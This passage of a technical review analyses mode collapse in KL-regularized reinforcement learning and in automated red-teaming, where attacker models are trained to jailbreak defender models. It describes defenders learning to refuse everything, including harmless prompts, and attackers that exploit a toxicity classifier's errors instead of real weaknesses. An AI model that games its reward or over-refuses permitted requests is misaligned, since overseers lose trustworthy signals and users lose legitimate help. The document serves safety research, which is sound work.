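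GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, apply the formula to a $\beta$ of 0.001, which they describe as common. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$. They conclude that a collapsed policy is often the correct solution to the problem researchers set, so good data, unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation would not prevent collapse.

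In one of their examples, a reply with a reward of 0.75 starts out 6.7 times as likely as a reply with a reward of 1. Training makes the two equally likely if $\beta$ is about 0.13. The common reply is still slightly more likely at 0.15, and the better one is slightly more likely at 0.1. At 0.01 the common reply practically disappears. Only a narrow range of $\beta$ keeps both replies in use, and that range differs for every pair.

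If two replies earn the same reward, they keep their starting odds relative to each other, whatever the penalty weight $\beta$. A good reply that starts out a thousand times rarer than an equally rewarded one therefore stays a thousand times rarer.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. It proves that, under the KL penalty, every reply the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, and it treats this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can be too small to matter. If two replies were equally likely under the starting model and one scores 2 points lower, then with $\beta$ at 0.04 it ends up about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less likely than the other, so no sample of practical size would contain it.

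### Training on rewards that contain no errors

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the reward could not be wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, to write either 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With KL weights from 0.001 to 0.03, all runs but one ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured.

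This is good evidence that collapse doesn't require a faulty reward, but the formula explains only part of the collapse seen here. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting odds, so the optimum can't explain why a run lost one answer completely unless those odds were already extreme. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the later conference version, says that the objective induces collapse regardless of the algorithm, but in this experiment the algorithm probably contributed too.

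Policy-gradient training can favour one of two equally rewarded answers because the policy already gives it more often. A language model turns numbers called logits into probabilities, and the most basic policy-gradient update raises an answer's logit by its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and a policy gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so A's logit rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B's by only 0.04. The KL penalty pushes the odds back towards their starting value, but a weak penalty does so slowly. Chance adds to the effect, since an answer that happens to appear more often in one batch is reinforced more and then appears more often in the next.

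A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes mode collapse to the update rule. It proposes a variant that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement, after which the updates stop. In its toy example, one action earns a reward of 10 and the other 100, and the policy starts out choosing the second 99% of the time. According to the post, the policy still doesn't collapse onto the second action under this variant. The example is much simpler than a test on a language model.

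Mathematics problems offer a more realistic case, because a program can check the final answer without a learned reward model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's reasoning before and after several kinds of training in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. The table shows results on the MATH problems. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and Self-BLEU measures overlap between its solutions.

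| Training | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.688 | 63.6% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 0.033 | 0.920 | 67.4% |
| Reward for the majority answer | 0.065 | 0.927 | 67.8% |
| Reward for consistent reasoning, plus a curiosity bonus | 0.082 | 0.789 | 68.2% |

Training with rewards checked against the true answers cut entropy by 78% and raised accuracy by about 4 points. Training on mathematics should narrow output somewhat, since wrong approaches ought to become rarer. But the last method reached slightly higher accuracy with more varied solutions, so the extra narrowing wasn't necessary for accuracy.

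### Rewarding the majority answer

Some systems train without true answers by sampling many solutions to a problem and rewarding whichever final answer is most common. If a policy gives the majority answer with probability $p$ and one other answer the rest of the time, the basic update raises $p$ at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. This rate is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so without a KL penalty $p$ approaches 1 whether or not the answer is right. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training stops when the odds of the majority answer reach $e^{1/\beta}$ times their starting value, which still puts $p$ very close to 1 when $\beta$ is small.

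Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could answer "0" to every problem and its answers would always match. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) explains why the KL penalty does little to stop this. Changing only the final answer alters a few tokens and adds little to the penalty, while collapsing the reasoning as well would add an amount that grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The paper proposes leaving the answer tokens out of both the reward update and the penalty, so that the policy can become consistent only by changing its reasoning.

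The same arithmetic applies to a defender that learns to refuse everything. If the starting model refuses 10% of the time, a policy that always refuses, with the same mix of wordings, has a KL divergence of only $\log 10$, or 2.3. With Ma and colleagues' $\beta$, the penalty is 0.09 points, so always refusing raises the objective if it improves the average toxicity score by more than that. Collapse onto one exact wording incurs a far larger penalty, so this mechanism explains a defender that always refuses better than it explains one that always uses the same sentence.

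### Human preference for typical text

Ordinary RLHF shows a similar loss. GX-Chen and colleagues cite an early source, Kirk and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), for the finding that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces diversity. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models.

More recent research traces the loss to one stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example replies, preserved diversity, but direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, then reduced it. After this training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, drew answers that all had the same meaning. That may be the right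 result for factual questions, but it would be more worrying for requests with many good answers.

Preference training can also narrow output because of what people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 research by Zhang and others on typicality bias, annotators' tendency to favour text to which the starting model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned human preferences perfectly would learn this bias too, and more comparisons wouldn't remove it.

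A short derivation shows how much a mild bias can matter. Let the reward be $q(y) + \gamma \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is the reply's quality and $\gamma$ is the strength of the preference for likely text. The optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\gamma/\beta}\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

Without the bias, two equally good replies with starting odds of 4 to 1 keep those odds. If $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 0.04, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 16 to 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is unchanged, they become 128 to 1. Among equally good replies, the bias therefore shifts probability towards the most common one and reduces the variety that would otherwise have been preserved from the starting model.

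*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If this restores variety, the trained model must still be able to produce the alternatives, even though it rarely offers them first.

It's unclear how far typicality bias affects a toxicity model. The Safe-RLHF annotators compared replies by harm, and a preference for familiar wording in good answers may not carry over to judgements of danger. Not every kind of training narrows output, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models can be less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both problems.

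### Stronger attacks and fewer kinds of attack

The trade-off between strength and variety appeared in one of the first experiments that trained a language model to attack another. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher as both the attacker and the target chatbot, and a 1.4-billion-parameter version to classify the chatbot's replies as offensive or not. The attacker first learned to imitate successful questions and then trained with reinforcement learning, while the chatbot stayed the same.

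The training loss was a weighted mixture of a KL penalty and the reinforcement-learning loss. The researchers tried three weights for the penalty, with these results:

| Penalty's share of the loss | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| 40% | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| 35% | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
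| 30% | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

Self-BLEU here runs to 100. In the last run, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible".

The nearest equivalent of $\beta$ in these runs is the penalty's share of the loss divided by the remaining share, which fell from 0.67 to 0.43 between the first and last runs. This reduction of about a third tripled the rate of offensive replies and cut the proportion of distinct three-word sequences by more than half. With the penalty at 40%, the attacks succeeded 60% more often than before reinforcement learning and were almost as varied. They were also about as effective and as varied as questions written by paid human adversaries, which drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time.

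The classifier was the same in every run, so differences in overfitting can't explain the pattern. But it may still have been inaccurate. Perez and colleagues warn that biased classifiers can produce many false successes, and stronger optimisation might have exploited the same errors more thoroughly. Their results show that the strength of optimisation controls how severe the collapse is. GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with two numbers is better evidence that collapse can happen even when the reward has no errors.

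A small replication of the method, *No Offense Taken* (2023), had mixed results. Reinforcement learning raised one GPT-2 attacker's success rate from 42% to 69% and its Self-BLEU from 51 to 59. Another attacker, which started from weaker examples, hardly improved, from 3.7% to 4.2%, and its Self-BLEU fell from 45 to 39. In these two runs, output narrowed only for the attacker that had found a successful pattern to repeat.

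### Paying the attacker for new attacks

If the objective doesn't reward variety, adding a reward for it should help. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* tested this with a GPT-2 attacker of 137 million parameters. Each attack earned the toxicity classifier's score plus two novelty rewards, one for sharing few word sequences with earlier attacks and one for differing from them in meaning. Both rewards compared the attack with all those the model had already written during training, so repeating an attack lowered its reward.

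Another term, an entropy bonus, rewarded randomness in the attacker's choices. On its own it barely helped, and it had no effect on diversity as measured by Self-BLEU. A policy that chooses evenly among ten attacks is quite random, but it keeps writing the same ten. Novelty rewards discourage this repetition because they depend on a record of what the attacker has already tried.

When the target was a plain GPT-2 model that continued film reviews, the novelty rewards raised diversity and left the success rate about the same. Against two models trained to follow instructions, they raised both. The researchers suggest that wider exploration helped because successful attacks were harder to find against these models. Each comparison used three random seeds. None of the KL weights the researchers tried matched this combination of success and diversity, and neither did raising the sampling temperature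 to 2. The trade-off that Perez and colleagues found therefore comes from their objective rather than from a general limit on attackers.

The toxicity classifier stayed the same throughout, so much of the repetition could be avoided without improving it. But its errors were not necessarily harmless. The same method found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training. In the four examples printed in the main text, Llama-2 politely declines or corrects an everyday question, and the classifier gives the reply a 51% to 94% chance of being toxic. The replies are muddled, but they don't look toxic. A novelty reward can lead an attacker to new classifier errors as well as to real weaknesses in the target model.

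*TriPlay-RL* (2026) adapts the idea to a system that trains models in three roles. It compares each successful attack only with earlier successes and subtracts a penalty based on

$$e^{kx}-1, \qquad k=\log(11/6)$$

where $x$ is the similarity. The expression is 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at a similarity of 1, so close copies cost disproportionately more. Since failed attacks don't enter the record, the attacker can keep working on an approach that hasn't yet succeeded without losing novelty.

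### Changing what the policy aims for

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy, which needs no measure of novelty. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for good replies and picks the good reply $z$ that the starting model finds most likely. Every other good reply $y$ then receives the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

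Suppose two good replies each earn a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 10% and 0.1%. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the rarer reply's reward rises by $0.04 \times \log 100$, or about 0.18. By the odds formula, this increase makes the two replies equally likely.

In the toy task with two numbers, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and kept the correct format. Collapse by design was much milder on realistic, open-ended requests, for which GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a learned reward model. A standard algorithm reduced the average number of distinct answers only from 4.01 to 3.88, which is within the margin of error, and the better version of MARA raised it to 4.62. MARA also scored higher than the standard algorithm on a second reward model not used in training. But diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.22 to about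 0.19 under every method, including MARA.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising the average reward, with the KL penalty only counteracting it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. If two outcomes both earn 1 and the policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, their rewards become about 1.1 and 10. (Each update has to treat the probability as a fixed number, because otherwise it cancels out of the average.) Without a KL penalty, the policy ends up choosing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Tripling every reward would then leave those proportions unchanged, which would be useful with an overfitted toxicity model. However, toxicity scores would first need a transformation, because they can be negative and probabilities can't.

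Both remedies depend on the reward model to identify good replies. MARA limits the damage from one extreme score, because a reply that scores 15 gets no more probability than one that just passes the threshold. But it also raises the reward of replies that are improbable under the starting model. If the reward model wrongly accepts some kinds of gibberish, MARA's target makes each accepted string as likely as each good reply. The accepted gibberish could then outnumber the good replies, because there are far more ways to write gibberish than sense.

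### How overfitting could still decide the severity

A pressure towards repetition that was present in both of Ma and colleagues' runs can't alone explain why the collapse was worse with the toxicity model trained on less data.

In the odds formula, the exponential comes from optimisation and the reward gap inside it comes from the reward model, so both can affect how much the output narrows. Suppose that 100 replies are equally good and equally likely at the start. An accurate reward model scores them equally, and at the optimum each keeps its 1% share. If an overfitted model overrates one of them by 0.3 points, an error too small to matter for most purposes, that reply's share rises to 95% when $\beta$ is 0.04, which removes almost all the variety.

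How much overfitting adds to the collapse therefore depends on how often good replies are equally good. Where one reply is better than the rest by a few tenths of a point, an accurate reward model causes a similar collapse, but onto the best reply. Ties may be common for the defender, because many refusals of a dangerous request are equally safe. However, the calculation describes the optimum, and the experiment with two numbers suggests that training can lose variety even among exact ties.

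Researchers could measure the two contributions by repeating Perez and colleagues' comparison inside adversarial training. They would run the well-trained toxicity model at several KL weights, plot the diversity of each side's output against its KL divergence from the starting model, and add the run with the overfitted toxicity model to the same plot. If that run fell on the curve, overfitting would have acted like a weaker KL penalty, and a larger $\beta$ should largely undo the extra repetition. If the run's output was less varied at the same divergence, the toxicity model's errors would themselves have added to the collapse.

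## The view that a fixed opponent is the cause

Several of the attackers described so far trained against a defender that never changed. Ma and colleagues argue that this is the main reason attackers become repetitive. Against a fixed defender, an attacker needs only one successful pattern, and training does not push it to find another. If the defender keeps changing, that pattern should eventually stop working, and the attacker then has to find a new one.

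They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Here the measure is the toxicity that an attacker can draw out of one fixed model, and a high score shows only that this model has at least one weakness. In their example, the single-opponent attacker mentioned earlier, 54.7% of attacks were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing.

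### Why cycles make a population useful

In rock-paper-scissors, every move beats one of the others and loses to the third. Practising against the opponent's latest move therefore leads round in a circle. Attack and defence can also form a cycle, as in this invented game, where the numbers are average toxicity scores:

| | Defender 1 resists direct requests | Defender 2 resists requests inside stories |
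|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | −4 | 4 |
| Requests inside stories | 4 | −4 |

Direct requests beat Defender 2, so the blue side switches to Defender 1. The red side then switches to stories, the blue side returns to Defender 2, and the red side returns to direct requests, without either side having improved.

Training against a population of attacks stops the defender from cycling between defences. If a new defender faces both attacks equally often, each existing defence averages 0, while a defence that resists both would average −4, so training rewards the defender for learning to resist both.

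The benefit for the attacker is less certain. Against an equal mixture of the two defenders, direct requests and stories each average 0, and so does any combination of them. Against any fixed mixture of opponents, some single attack does at least as well as a varied strategy. GRTS, Ma and colleagues' training loop, keeps the blue population frozen while it trains each new attacker, so under the toxicity score alone, that attacker can still settle on one pattern for a given conversation. The variety may then be between attackers rather than within any one of them.

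A mixture of defenders can still slow the narrowing by shrinking the gap between two attacks. In the invented game, direct requests score 8 points more than stories against Defender 2 alone, but the two score the same against an equal mixture. With Ma and colleagues' KL weight of 0.04, however, the mixture has to be very close to equal for this to help much. If Defender 2 appears 51% of the time, the gap is only 0.16 points, yet the optimum still favours direct requests by a factor of about 55, according to the odds formula in the previous section.

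Ma and colleagues say that their game does contain cycles. Their evidence is that the spread of payoffs grew and then shrank over the iterations of GRTS, like the outline of a spinning top. The "spinning top" hypothesis in game theory holds that real games have many cycles among middling strategies and few among the best. But payoffs can vary widely without cycles. If every payoff were the attacker's strength minus the defender's, the same attacker would be best against every defender, however large the spread. A more direct test would be to look for pairs of attackers whose ranking reverses from one defender to another.

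### What the convergence proposition assumes

Ma and colleagues' proof that GRTS approaches an equilibrium treats each side's strategy as a running mixture. In each iteration the new strategy is

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{old strategy} \;+\; \alpha\times(\text{best response} + \text{error})$$

The proof requires the weight $\alpha$ to shrink over time, the errors to behave like random noise that averages out, and the game to be either zero-sum or a potential game.

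The condition on the errors is the hardest to meet. Each new attacker starts from the same fine-tuned model, so PPO may find the same attack in every iteration and miss the same better one, and errors that repeat this way don't average out.

The stated condition on $\alpha$ is also incomplete, because it limits how slowly the weight may shrink but not how quickly. If $\alpha$ were $1/t^2$ from the second iteration onwards, half of the starting strategy would remain in the mixture forever, even if it did not belong in the equilibrium.

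Even at an exact equilibrium, the attacks need not be varied. If one attack were the best against every defence, the attacker would repeat it at equilibrium. The proposition is about whether either side could do better by switching strategies, so any variety has to come from the game itself or from the diversity bonus, which the proof requires to vanish.

### Results against fixed and changing opponents

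The best evidence for the view comes from four matches. Ma and colleagues trained one defender against a fixed attacker and one attacker against a fixed defender, then tested each against a model from GRTS.

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against this attacker | −9.65 |
| From GRTS | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
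| Trained against the fixed defender | From GRTS | −6.90 |

The models trained against a fixed opponent beat that opponent easily but lost clearly to the GRTS models. This fits the claim that the fixed-opponent models had learned one opponent's weaknesses. However, the GRTS models took many rounds of training on both sides to produce, while each of the others took one, so the matches don't show how much of the GRTS models' advantage came from the changing opponents and how much from the extra training.

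Tests on eight open models from other developers suggest that a few iterations with a population are not enough. Averaging Ma and colleagues' results for the third round of dialogue gives these attack success rates:

| Attacker | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only, before reinforcement learning | 13% |
| Trained against a fixed defender | 12% |
| GRTS, iteration 5 | 14% |
| GRTS, iteration 12 | 32% |

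Training an attacker against a fixed defender did not improve its average success rate on unfamiliar defenders. The GRTS attacker from iteration 5 was hardly better. Its success rate was higher than the fixed-opponent attacker's on three of the eight models, lower on four and the same on one. By iteration 12, the GRTS attacker had the highest rate on all eight.

First-round attack success fell from 52% to 1% during GRTS. This is weaker evidence that populations help, because a defender can learn to resist a fixed set of training prompts without training against a changing attacker.

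Ma and colleagues' curves show diversity falling steeply in the models trained against one opponent, while the GRTS models kept more variety on both sides. The paper gives no figures for the difference. Some or all of it could come from a bonus that the GRTS red team models earned for diverse attacks, since the objective listed for the fixed-opponent training contains only the reward. The curiosity-driven experiments in the previous section showed that novelty rewards can preserve variety even against a fixed target.

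Longer dialogues may also have added variety. GPT-4's classification of the attacks suggests that the red team models tended to stay on a topic while it worked and switch when it didn't. Ma and colleagues tested one to five rounds per dialogue and found that defenders trained on three to five rounds combined safety and helpfulness better than those trained on one or two. The researchers attribute this to the more varied conversations, since a model trained on a narrow set of prompts and answers easily becomes repetitive.

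### How collapse passes from one player to the other

If the blue team model answers every attack with nearly the same refusal, the attacks hardly differ in the harm they cause. Their scores can still differ because the toxicity model scores each attack together with the reply, but most of that difference comes from the toxicity model's errors.

Gao and colleagues' formula for the share of a reward gain that is real shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the real harm at first varies between exchanges with a standard deviation of 4, and the toxicity model's error with a standard deviation of 1. About 94% of any gain in score is then real. After the collapse, the standard deviation of the harm might fall to 0.5. If the attacker has also drifted into text unlike the toxicity model's training data, the standard deviation of the error might grow to 5, and only about 1% of any gain would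 be real.

The attacker is now learning almost entirely from errors in its rewards. If an odd phrase raises the score, the attacker will repeat it. The blue team model's rewards are equally unreliable on such text, so they don't lead that model back to sensible replies.

Collapse can also start with the attacker. If nearly every message asks about stealing, the blue team model can refuse everything without losing reward, because it rarely gets a question it should answer. Its uniform refusals then start the same process.

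A population interrupts this process because new attackers in GRTS don't inherit the weights of a collapsed one, and they may train against older defenders whose replies still vary. But every pairing uses the same toxicity model. The request for headlines about Donald Trump scored high against all three defenders that received it, so an attacker training against a mixture of them would still have learned to make it. Changing the defender removes a false success only if the new defender behaves differently where the toxicity model is wrong.

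### The overfitted run also had a population

Ma and colleagues used GRTS with both toxicity models, so the opponents also changed in the run that was less stable and had worse mode collapse. A fixed opponent therefore can't explain the difference between the two runs, and a population of opponents was not enough to protect training from a poor toxicity model.

The population of opponents may still have helped. Finding out would take one more run, with the overfitted toxicity model and a fixed opponent. If that run collapsed further, it would mean the population had limited the damage. If it collapsed equally, it would probably mean the toxicity model's errors had overwhelmed any benefit from changing opponents.

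The same toxicity model scored the four matches and the attacks on open models. As defenders become safer, they have fewer real weaknesses, so a larger share of the high scores an attacker can still get may be scoring errors. Such errors might explain part of the 32% success rate of the attacker from iteration 12.

### Self-play with a different judge

More recent experiments avoid some of these problems. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Self-RedTeam has no stored population, but each role faces a changing opponent because both train at every step.

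The attacker rewrites prompts from a set of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each side reasons in text the other can't see before writing its message. The judge is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that decides whether the request is harmful and whether the reply is harmful or a refusal. The defender loses reward for refusing a harmless request, so refusing everything is no longer a safe strategy. Because the judge gives yes-or-no answers, overfitting could make its answers wrong but couldn't inflate its scores.

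The researchers also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. GPT-4o sorted the resulting attacks into 35 known tactics, and 86.3% used the same one. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. This result is clearer than Ma and colleagues' curves and supports their claim about fixed opponents.

When the researchers removed the private reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all, less diverse even than those from the attacker with a fixed opponent. A changing opponent was therefore not enough to produce variety, which complicates the view that a fixed opponent is the cause.

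A defender trained alone on a fixed set of attacks quickly reached near-perfect safety on those attacks, but that safety carried over less well to others. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks.

| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.2% |
| Defender only | 51.4% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% |
| Self-play | 27.2% |

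Self-play without private reasoning generated repetitive attacks but still produced a defender almost as robust as the one from full self-play. A defender can evidently become robust without facing diverse attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, though, the defender trained without private reasoning complied with only 52.8% of harmless prompts written to look suspicious, compared with 93.6% for the one trained with the full method and some added imitation training.

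The defenders were also safer according to judges that were not used in training. For example, the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8% as measured by the HarmBench classifier. Training a smaller model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, worked slightly better than training it with WildGuard on 8 of 11 safety measures. The defenders are therefore unlikely to have merely learned WildGuard's errors. These checks test the defender, so they provide less evidence about whether every attack the attacker was rewarded for really succeeded.

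### Collapse against a defender that keeps learning

Attackers have also lost diversity in experiments where the defender was learning too. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft alternately trained Qwen2.5 attackers and a Qwen2.5 defender with GRPO. GPT-4.1 judged the exchanges, and separate rewards encouraged coherent attacks and helpful answers to harmless requests. The defenders reached competitive safety, but the attackers' diversity collapsed, and two recent techniques for preventing such collapse didn't solve the problem. This set-up had neither a fixed opponent nor a small reward model trained on too few comparisons.

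Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that AdvGame's developers had earlier found GRPO unstable when training an attacker and a defender together, and chose a form of direct preference optimisation instead. So an opponent that is also being trained doesn't guarantee stability either.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the collapse with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker and a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini. The attacker received a reward only when the HarmBench classifier classified an attack as successful. Tava measured diversity as the average embedding distance between attacks written for the same harmful goal, divided by the untrained attacker's average. After 24 updates of the attacker and 12 of the defender, diversity in the three runs was 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting level. In two of the runs, diversity had first risen well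 above that level, so a short experiment could have suggested that training the two models together made attacks more varied.

A second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested the opponent's role by freezing the defender in one run and updating it in another. A third run updated the defender but halved the attacker's learning rate. The study measured success rates against the untrained defender.

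| | Updated defender | Frozen defender | Updated defender, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity kept, iteration 12 | 89% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Diversity kept, iteration 24 | 55% | 52% | 71% |
| Attack success, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The difference between the first two runs had almost vanished by iteration 24, although the results at iteration 12 would have looked like strong support for Ma and colleagues. In most late iterations of both runs, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. Updating the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it.

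Even the delay is uncertain, because each condition had only one run. The first two runs already differed in diversity at iteration 2, before the first defender update could have had any effect.

Tava also examined whether defender updates made old attacks stop working, as the argument for changing opponents requires. Attacks that resembled a recent success were about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed than others. In the run with an updated defender, this advantage was 14.1 points just after an update and 12.7 points between updates, so the updates did not measurably reduce it. Each update consisted of only about 12 small training steps, which changed the defender too little to move the attacker away from its most common pattern. The attacker's success rate against the current defender stayed near 60% late in the run.

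A stronger defender might have preserved more variety. In Self-RedTeam, where attacks stayed diverse, the defender improved until the attacker's success declined. But Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained a fairly safe defender, and their attacker collapsed anyway. Private reasoning could also explain the difference, since Self-RedTeam lost its diversity without it and the Qwen2.5 attackers in the other experiments were ordinary chat models with no separate reasoning step. None of these experiments kept a population of earlier defenders as GRTS does, so they test changing opponents in general more than Ma and colleagues' specific remedy.

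## Whether retraining the reward model repairs the fault or reinforces it

Ma and colleagues kept the toxicity model fixed while the opponents changed, so every new attacker could exploit the same errors. An obvious remedy is to have people judge the exchanges from training and to retrain the toxicity model on their judgments. Iterated RLHF does this with a single chat model. Each round collects comparisons of the current policy's replies, retrains the reward model on them, and trains the policy again.

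Two studies appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether retraining the reward model repairs its faults. Wolf and colleagues found that reward models became more reliable over four rounds. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining on the policy's own output can reinforce the errors the policy is exploiting.

### Four rounds with simulated labels

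Wolf and colleagues used a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, it wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better reply in each pair. A 70-million-parameter reward model trained on these choices for five epochs, and the policy then trained on the reward model's scores for 6,000 PPO steps. Most versions of the experiment used eight random seeds, and one used four.

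In the first round, gold reward turned negative at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that point, provided the policy had restarted from the original model each time. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

The researchers compared three sets of training data for the reward model: the latest round's comparisons, all comparisons so far, and a sample of constant total size drawn from every round. Using all comparisons gave the highest gold reward, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling was only slightly better than using only the latest round.

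These results help separate the benefit of newer data from the benefit of more data. A reward model trained on the latest round alone did much better than the first round's model with no more comparisons, so comparisons from an already optimised policy must have been more useful. Pooling the rounds gave four times as many comparisons by the fourth round, and most of its advantage probably came from this increase, since sampling from every round without increasing the total helped little.

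The amount of data also affects overfitting. A thousand comparisons is fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance, and five passes allow plenty of memorisation. The first reward model may well have overfitted, although the study doesn't report accuracy on unseen comparisons. Human labels are less consistent than a gold model's, so pooling them might help less or require more data.

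Pooling makes each round of reward model training longer than the last, so Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models themselves, by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially and came close to pooling by the fourth round.

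### Restarting the policy or continuing it

Retraining the reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already overoptimised. Wolf and colleagues tested this by continuing each round from the previous round's policy instead of restarting. The continued policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted each round, using the same method of sampling comparisons, improved every round.

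They attribute the failure to a loss of entropy. PPO can reinforce only replies that the policy writes. Suppose a policy has collapsed so far that it writes a better kind of reply once in a million attempts. A round of 6,000 steps with batches of 32 uses at most 192,000 replies, so the better kind would probably never appear, however highly the new reward model would score it.

A compromise is to start each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. This improved the average gold reward from round to round, especially with the larger reward model, but the most badly overoptimised seeds did not recover. Restarting was the most reliable choice, but it discards the policy's useful learning each round along with its faults.

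### Comparing whole distributions of scores

The average gold reward can hide errors among the highest-scoring replies, which have the most influence on the policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first rescaled both sets of scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If $p$ and $p'$ are two proxy scores and $g$ and $g'$ are two gold scores, the squared discrepancy is

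$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,g)]$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions are the same, scores are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the result is zero.

Suppose the proxy reward scores half the replies 1 and half −1, while the gold reward scores 90% of them 0.33 and 10% −3. Both sets of scores have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1, but only the gold scores show that a few replies are disastrous. With the kernel $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two score distributions is about 0.28.

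In every round of the experiments, MMD fell at first and then rose again at high KL. After a policy restarts, its replies gradually come to resemble those in the reward model's training data, which earlier policies wrote. Further PPO training then moves the policy towards replies unlike any that have been labelled. MMD rose fastest in the first round, when the reward model had learned only from the original model's replies. Retraining thus makes the reward model accurate on a wider range of replies, but the policy can still move outside that range.

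Rescaling removes any inflation of the scores, so MMD can't detect the larger reward scale in Ma and colleagues' overfitted run. MMD also doesn't measure whether each reply received the right score. If three replies have gold rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and the reward model gives them 1, 0 and −1, the distributions are identical even though the ranking is reversed. In the fourth round, training on only the latest comparisons gave consistently low MMD, but pooling comparisons across rounds led to higher gold reward.

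### The policy as leader and the reward model as follower

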